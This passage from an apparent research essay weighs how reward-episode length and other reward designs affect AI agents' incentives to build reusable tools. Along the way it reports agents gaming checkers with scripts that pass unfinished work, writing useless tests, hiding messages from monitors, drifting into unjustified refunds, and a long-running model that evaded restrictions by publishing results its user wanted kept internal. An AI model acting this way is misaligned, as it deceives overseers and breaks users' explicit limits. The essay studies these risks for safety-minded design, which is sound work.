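The opening example shows how such a loop could select for building reusable tools. A throwaway script earns 6 points on every file, while a general parser earns 1 on the first file and 9 on each later one. Over two files, the scripts earn 12 points and the parser earns 10. But Krueger and colleagues ranked learners by their reward on the last step before each replacement. A loop that ranked agents by their score on the second file would keep the agent that wrote the parser, which scored 9 rather than 6 on that file, even though it had earned less overall.

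If many agents share one library, that comparison no longer holds, because an agent that writes nothing can use a parser another agent wrote. The incentive to build tools could return if an operator selected whole groups. Suppose ten groups of agents each share a library for a month, and the operator then copies the agents from the groups with the best libraries. Building a general tool still lowers the builder's reward within its group, but the operator would tend to copy groups whose agents habitually build. A developer who compares several training runs and keeps the one with the best library is doing the same selection by hand, though it is much weaker with only a few runs to choose from.

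The danger comes from how the operator judges a library. Selection based on size favours agents that pad the library. If the operator instead uses the success rate on later tasks, selection favours useful tools, but also scripts that make the checker accept unfinished work. No agent would have been rewarded for leaving such a script, so a developer who looked only at the per-task reward would see no reason to expect one. This is an extrapolation from very simple environments, and nobody seems to have tested it with tool libraries.

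Krueger and colleagues rotated learners between copies of the environment. Rotating agents between libraries in the same way would separate them from the benefits of the tools they build, including good ones. Rotation didn't work in the news simulation, so an operator shouldn't rely on it without testing.

### Faults that tools carry between tasks

Stored tools can cause harm even if nobody trains the agent any further. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), an agent did two similar tasks in a row and could save a tool from the first to use in the second. In one case, the first task was to unpack an archive into a folder. The archive in the second task might contain a file with a path designed to write outside that folder, so a tool that worked on the first archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

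Across 25 such pairs and eight models, the agent behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The tool itself was unsafe in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check.

These figures don't show how much of the danger came from reuse. An agent that wrote new code for the second archive might have made the same mistake, and the main results don't compare the two approaches. Shao and colleagues also chose each pair to expose a particular weakness, so ordinary tasks would produce a much lower rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked as the safest model but was also the judge, which makes its ranking less convincing.

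In another of their cases, a tool became unsafe when its setting changed. An agent wrote it to find personal details in customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. The list may have been adequate for those records, but the agent later used the tool on medical records, where it missed ages and postal codes that could identify patients. An agent rewarded for reuse has more reason to apply an old tool to a new kind of work. If the agent had written a new script instead, it might have considered medical privacy, though it might not have.

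Reuse doesn't necessarily increase the average number of failed tasks. Suppose one script in ten is faulty. If an agent writes a new script for each of a hundred tasks, about ten tasks fail. If it uses one tool throughout, there is a 10% chance that all hundred fail. The average is still ten, but a faulty tool causes ten times that many failures. A single careful review of the shared tool could protect all hundred tasks. A 5,000-token review would be hard to justify for a script used once, but it would add only 50 tokens per task for the shared tool.

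Shao and colleagues propose two checks along these lines but didn't test either. One scans a tool before it enters the library, and in the other a model judges whether the tool is safe in each new setting. Tools from outside also need checking. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular public projects, the most cautious of six models refused in only 7.28% of cases to turn them into tools. When told to assess safety first, it refused in 69% of cases.

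Written memories can change an agent's behaviour just as tools can. In a simulation of customer service, Shao and colleagues let an agent keep records of past conversations and their ratings. Its behaviour was stable for about fifty conversations, but then it gave an unjustified refund, received a high rating, and began offering refunds much too readily. The model's parameters had not changed, so shorter episodes in a later round of training wouldn't have prevented this, though clearing or reviewing the records might have.

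### Agents that run for a long time

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model that worked on its own for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It once published results on a public site after its user had told it to share them only internally. Checks on single actions missed some of this behaviour, because a series of acceptable-looking steps could be unacceptable as a whole. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs.

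OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows all of the work and can interrupt it. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the following weeks.

This is evidence about running time. The company had built the model for long tasks, so being trained with credit assigned over long episodes may have contributed to its persistence, but the account doesn't compare it with a similar model trained on shorter episodes. A more capable model trained on short episodes might have persisted just as much if its operator had let it run as long.

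### Whether any of this applies to tool-making

No study seems to have varied only the credit period of a tool-making agent and then measured harm. MONA varied only credit, but its agents kept no tool library and its language-model tasks had just two steps. Wang and colleagues varied the rewards for making tools, but measured success and token use. Shao and colleagues gave their agents stored tools but didn't change the models' training. A sceptic can fairly say that the case against longer episodes for tool-making rests on analogy.

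Current chains give an agent little to gain from seizing resources, since even the longest described in the previous section had only about a dozen tasks, such as mathematics problems. But a short chain can still be risky if an early step can change how a later one earns its reward. Agents in the MONA paper needed only two steps to learn to write useless tests or hide a message from a monitor. In Wang and colleagues' chains, the first task passes on functions, but AppWorld supplies the checks for both tasks, so an agent has much less chance to lower the standard for its own work. A two-task chain in which the agent also wrote the tests for its tools would probably be riskier than a ten-task chain in which it couldn't change them.

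## Choosing an episode length, and other ways to reward tool-making

Each task added to an episode gives a tool more chances to repay its cost, but the benefit of adding tasks shrinks quickly. In the running example, making the tool takes 12,000 tokens and using it saves 6,000 per task. If every episode starts with an empty library, so that the agent has to make the tool again, the net saving per task in an episode of T tasks is

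$$6{,}000 - \frac{12{,}000}{T}$$

| Tasks in the episode | Net saving per task | Share of the 6,000-token ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 33% |
| 5 | 3,600 | 60% |
| 10 | 4,800 | 80% |
| 20 | 5,400 | 90% |
| 50 | 5,760 | 96% |

These figures are calculated from an invented example, not measured. Going from two tasks to three adds 2,000 tokens to the saving per task. Going from nine to ten adds 133, and from 49 to 50 adds about five.

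The same pattern holds for any tool that similar tasks all need. If the tool breaks even after k tasks, the net saving per task over an episode of T tasks is 1 − k/T of its maximum. Reaching 80% of the maximum therefore takes five times as many tasks as breaking even, and reaching 90% takes ten times as many.

Some real tools would need long episodes by this standard. The checking programs in *AgentProofBench* broke even on fees after a median of 12 assessments with one model and 10 with another, and individual programs took from 2 to 36. If each task needs one assessment, an episode would need 50 to 60 tasks to recover 80% of the possible saving with the median program, and 180 with the slowest.

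Rarely needed tools are even harder to encourage with longer episodes. In the earlier forecasting example, a general version that 5% of tasks need took 160 tasks to make up for the extra tokens used to build it. If the agent gets the idea only when it meets such a task, on average at the twentieth, the episode needs about 180 tasks. Even an endless episode would save only 50 tokens per task, so lengthening episodes is a poor way to get tools like this one.

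A long episode also doesn't ensure that the agent chooses its tools well. *AllocBench* gave models 60 mathematics problems of eight kinds and let them make at most three tools. Three kinds came up about 13 to 23 times each and the other five only one to six times, so the best policy was to wait until a kind had recurred before making a tool for it. Four models did this fairly well when the same choice involved keeping coloured balls, committing to a colour the first time they saw it in only 4% to 28% of cases. When they had to write and run real scripts, they made 88% to 100% of their tools the first time they saw a kind of problem.

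Those four models had finished training, so the result doesn't show what training on long episodes would do. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on the version with balls. Training reduced how often it committed on first sight from 74% to 6%, but it got no better at choosing which scripts to write. Training on long episodes probably has to include writing tools if it is to improve how models invest in them.

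### When the library outlasts the episode

The calculation changes if the operator keeps the library between episodes. Take 99 tasks divided into 33 episodes of three. If each episode starts with an empty library, the agents make the tool 33 times and save 198,000 tokens in total. If the library carries over, the first agent makes the tool once and the total saving is 582,000 tokens. Lengthening the episodes to ten tasks without keeping the library would save only about 475,000.

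But an agent has to add the tool to the library before others can use it. With three-task episodes, the first agent has a reason to make the tool, since it takes 12,000 tokens to make and saves 18,000 on that agent's own tasks. With one-task episodes, any agent that made the tool would be 6,000 tokens worse off, so none has a reason to make it, and the operator misses out on the net saving of 582,000 tokens. The maker would get credit for only 6,000 of the 594,000 tokens the tool would save before subtracting the tokens used to make it, or about 1%. Economists call the other 99% a positive externality, a benefit that goes to people other than the one who produces it.

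Three-task episodes fix this for the 12,000-token tool but not for tools that take far more tokens to build. If an agent used 40,000 tokens to build a tool with the same saving per use, it would end its episode with a net loss of 22,000 tokens, although the operator would save a net 554,000 over the 99 tasks. The agent also has little reason to write a clear description, since it already knows what the tool does.

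If several episodes run at once and share the library, each agent may have a reason to wait for another to make the tool. An agent that makes the tool in its first task gains 6,000 tokens over three tasks. An agent that works directly in its first task, then uses a tool another agent made, gains 12,000. If every agent waits, no tool gets made and none of them gains anything.

If an operator's tool library lasts across episodes, an episode therefore needs to be only long enough to justify making each tool once. A longer episode mainly encourages tools that take more work to make. The operator can also keep the episode short and reward tool-making another way.

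### A short chain of similar tasks

With a short chain, the designer forecasts which tasks will call for the same tool and groups them. The agent learns from the later tasks whether the tool was any good. This requires the designer to know which tasks are alike. AppWorld supplies that information, but for mathematics problems Ouyang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro label each problem with its topic and common pitfalls, then grouped problems with similar labels.

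As with SAGE's chains, reuse is almost certain during training, so the agent may wrongly learn to expect it everywhere. In *EASE*, the model that writes skills can't see the coming tasks, but it trains only on sequences of related ones. It practices deciding what a related task will need, but gets very little practice judging whether one will come.

Chains also slow training, because the agent has to finish one task before starting the next. Wang and colleagues estimate that two-task chains roughly double the time for the same number of attempts.

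A fixed chain gives no credit for tools made in its last task. A rolling window would avoid this. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that credits each action with the rewards from the current step and the next M steps, plus an overseer's estimate of the prospects after that. If each step were a task and M were two, every action would be credited with rewards from three tasks, wherever it fell in the sequence, so the agent would make the 12,000-token tool the first time it encountered the work.

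The window excludes rewards after its end, which a discount factor would only reduce. Those rewards can still influence the present choice indirectly, because they affect the agent's choices in the next task, which affect what the present choice earns. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than crediting the whole episode, but they say the effects are hard to predict.

### Paying now for expected reuse

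An overseer, either a person or another model, can instead keep the episode to one task and give extra reward for a tool that later agents will probably use. This is MONA's approval term applied to tools.

In the running example, making the tool takes 6,000 more tokens in the current task than working directly, but it saves a net 48,000 over ten tasks. A bonus worth just over 6,000 tokens is enough to make building the tool the better choice within the current task. If the agent loses a point of reward for every thousand tokens, as in the parser example, the overseer has to add slightly more than six points.

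The bonus is a number in the training signal, so giving it uses no tokens, but its size affects what the agent does. An overseer could set the bonus at the 54,000 tokens the tool should save in the nine later tasks. The agent would then make any tool that it expected to save more tokens than building it would use, even if the overseer didn't know how many that was. But the agent would also have a reason to use up to 54,000 tokens making a worthless tool look valuable. The smaller bonus limits that waste to about 6,000 tokens per task, but the overseer has to know roughly how much the agent loses by building.

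The forecast can be rough. If either all nine later tasks will need the tool or none will, granting the bonus is worthwhile whenever the chance that all nine will need it is above one in nine. Refusing a good tool loses 48,000 tokens and approving a useless one loses 6,000, so the overseer should lean towards approving.

### Objections to the payment

Overseers may be bad even at rough forecasts. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the text of two skills and asked which would improve an agent's results more. Over 151 pairs, it chose correctly 46.4% of the time, which is close to chance. When the real difference was five percentage points or more, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so the skill it judged better from the text was usually the less useful one.

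The right answer also depends on which model will use the skill. In the same study, one spreadsheet skill raised one model's score by 1.8 points and another's by 9.5. Across all combinations of writer, user and type of work, a quarter of the skills made results worse.

Better instructions helped the judge choose correctly. Huang and colleagues compared good and bad skills and found three signs of a good one: it explains how particular failures happen, gives specific actions, and lists risky actions to avoid. With these criteria, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 73.8% of the time. They seem to have tested the criteria on the same pairs they drew them from, so that figure is probably too high. A more convincing result is that giving the criteria to the models that write skills improved the results in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55 points on average. A generic list, with items such as clarity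 and tone, lowered them by 0.59 points.

These judgements concern how much a skill helps an agent that has it, which corresponds to the saving per use. They don't cover how often the work will come up, which an overseer would do better to estimate from task records than from the tool's text.

A simple quality score would be an even weaker basis for rewarding tool-makers. In *SkillCenter* (2026), a large skill library, GPT-5.2 rated 114,565 skills from 1 to 5 and gave about 82% of them exactly 4. A reward based on that score would be the same for most makers, whether or not their skills were useful. Ouyang and colleagues had more success using a judge model's score as a small part of their skill-writer's reward. Without it, success on household tasks fell from 61.2% to 58.6%, although the drop is smaller than the variation between their runs. Their main reward came from real results on later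 tasks, so this isn't evidence that a judge's forecast would work alone.

An overseer could delegate the forecast to somebody better informed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a prediction market or a research team, but point out that a good forecaster may predict success without explaining how it will happen. Traders might correctly expect agents to use a script constantly because it makes the checker accept unfinished work. The overseer would then reward the creation of the script without knowing why agents use it.

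A second worry is that agents will write tools that only look reusable. It's easy to add options, generic names and long documentation to a script that nobody needs. Carlsmith observes that a short-sighted agent that fools its supervisor this way produces plans that look good but don't work, which is much less alarming than plans for seizing power. The waste can still add up. An agent that spent 6,000 tokens on a sham tool in each of a hundred tasks would waste 600,000, slightly more than one good tool would save over the same tasks. Rewarding only work that the library doesn't already cover would help, as would checking a random sample of tools by hand.

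The obvious remedy is to reward an agent when later agents use the tools it made. SAGE's bonus for reuse does this within a two-task chain. But the reward for making a tool then depends on later tasks, so the credit period again includes them, however the designer defines an episode. This gives the agent a reason to exaggerate in a tool's description, or to leave files that only its own tool can read.

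The overseer could also try the tool on a sample of old tasks, a middle option between relying only on a forecast and rewarding real use. The agent can't affect which tasks arrive, and the overseer can keep the sample separate from live work. But this ties approval to an outcome, and hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues did something similar in their loan test. A script that fools the checker would also score well on old tasks, so the sample is evidence of savings only if the tool can't affect how the overseer measures them.

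Records of past use could also improve the forecasts. If tools for reading documents have usually had many users, the overseer can give a larger reward for the next one without rewarding the earlier makers. This probably weakens the link to the future but doesn't remove it, since an agent that filled the records with misleading uses would gradually teach the overseer to reward the wrong tools.

### Tool-making as a task of its own

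The operator can make building a tool a separate task, so that the tokens spent on it don't count against another task. For example, the operator tells one agent to write a parser for customer records, and the agent's episode ends with a test of the parser on sample files. The 12,000 tokens spent writing the parser are then part of doing the assigned task. If the sample files contain as much work as five ordinary tasks, the parser saves 6,000 tokens per task, or 30,000 in all, for a net saving of 18,000 within that episode.

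Whoever commissions the tool, rather than its maker, now has to forecast demand. A person might forecast it from a work schedule, or software might count recurring requests across tasks, as the ski-rental rule requires. PACE, a decision rule from Ming and colleagues, limits the damage from a wrong forecast. Before committing to making a program, it reserves enough tokens to make the program and to do the work directly if the program fails, so that total use stays within a cumulative budget.

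A separate job also lets the operator choose a model that is good at making tools, which may not be the one that is best at the work. On spreadsheet tasks, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored highest without skills but wrote the least useful skills. Its skills raised scores by 1.7 points on average, while those written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much weaker performer, raised them by 5.9.

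Training a model to make tools can matter more than its general ability. On Ouyang and colleagues' household tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 61.2% of the time with skills from a curator of the same size that they had trained for the role. It succeeded 50.7% of the time with skills from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model that they hadn't trained for it. When Gemini did the tasks, the results were about the same, at 80.2% with the trained curator's skills and 79.3% with Gemini's. The trained curator had worked only with the small model during training, so what it learned carried over to a very different model.

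This division of labour has drawbacks. The maker has to learn from records what the agent doing the work already knows, and reading long records uses tokens. The maker may also write tools that fit only the test cases. If the sample files all use the same date format, a parser that handles only that format gets full marks. Because the maker's only job is to make tools, it has no reason to report that a tool isn't worth making unless its reward allows for that answer.

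| Design | Forecast needed | Who makes it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chain of similar tasks | Which tasks can share a tool | The designer, when grouping tasks | The agent learns to expect reuse everywhere, and gets no credit for savings after the chain |
| Payment for expected reuse | How often later agents will use this tool, and what each use will save | The overseer, during the current task | The overseer misjudges tools, or agents write tools that only look reusable |
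| Tool-making as its own task | Whether a kind of work will recur often enough to justify commissioning a tool | The operator or a scheduling program | Nobody needs the tool, or it works only on the test cases |

A designer might combine these methods by training a maker on short chains, where it learns from real results what a good tool looks like, and then having a scheduler decide when to give it work.

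### The case for short episodes and the case for long ones

The best argument for short episodes is that lengthening them raises a tool's saving per task much less than it raises the number of tokens an agent can use on preparations and still gain overall. Going from ten tasks to fifty raises the saving per task from the 12,000-token tool by a fifth, from 4,800 to 5,760 tokens. For preparations worth 6,000 tokens per task, the limit rises fivefold, from 60,000 to 300,000 tokens, and those preparations include elaborate ways of deceiving a checker. With a lasting library, the operator can get most of the benefit from three-task episodes. Carlsmith argues that much valuable work, such as finding bugs in a codebase or running short experiments, doesn't seem to require an agent with long-term goals, and writing a parser looks similar.

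The same fivefold increase is also an argument for long episodes, because it applies to honest tools too. A tool that takes 100,000 tokens to make and saves 6,000 per task is worth making in a fifty-task episode but not in a ten-task one. Short episodes produce such tools only if somebody recognises their value in advance, and Huang and colleagues' results give little reason to trust an unaided judge to do that. Using a tool tests it in ways a forecast can't. Carlsmith is wary of training models towards long-term goals but thinks developers may do it anyway, partly because the alternatives might not be competitive.

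Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many valuable tools take a lot of work to build or are rarely needed, and on whether an overseer can identify them. Long episodes add risk for little benefit if most useful tools break even within a few tasks. But if much of the value comes from tools that break even only after fifty tasks or more, short episodes require very good forecasts.

Those who favour short episodes would have to show that bonuses or commissioned tools bring most of the benefit that long episodes would. They would need to record the overseer's forecast for each tool when it gives the bonus, then compare that forecast with how often the tool is later used and how much each use saves. They would also have to measure what share of the tools that earned a bonus were never used, and check whether that share rises as agents learn during training what overseers like.

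Those who favour long episodes would have to extend the comparison of identically trained copies suggested earlier to episodes of, say, one, three, ten and fifty tasks, and measure the net saving at each length. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the resources used to develop a tool together with its later users, and Wei and colleagues add that development and savings should both be measured in whichever resource is scarce. Because an agent with no chance to tamper would look equally safe at every length, the test would also need a real opportunity to cheat, such as a checker that the agent could alter in an early task to its advantage in later ones.
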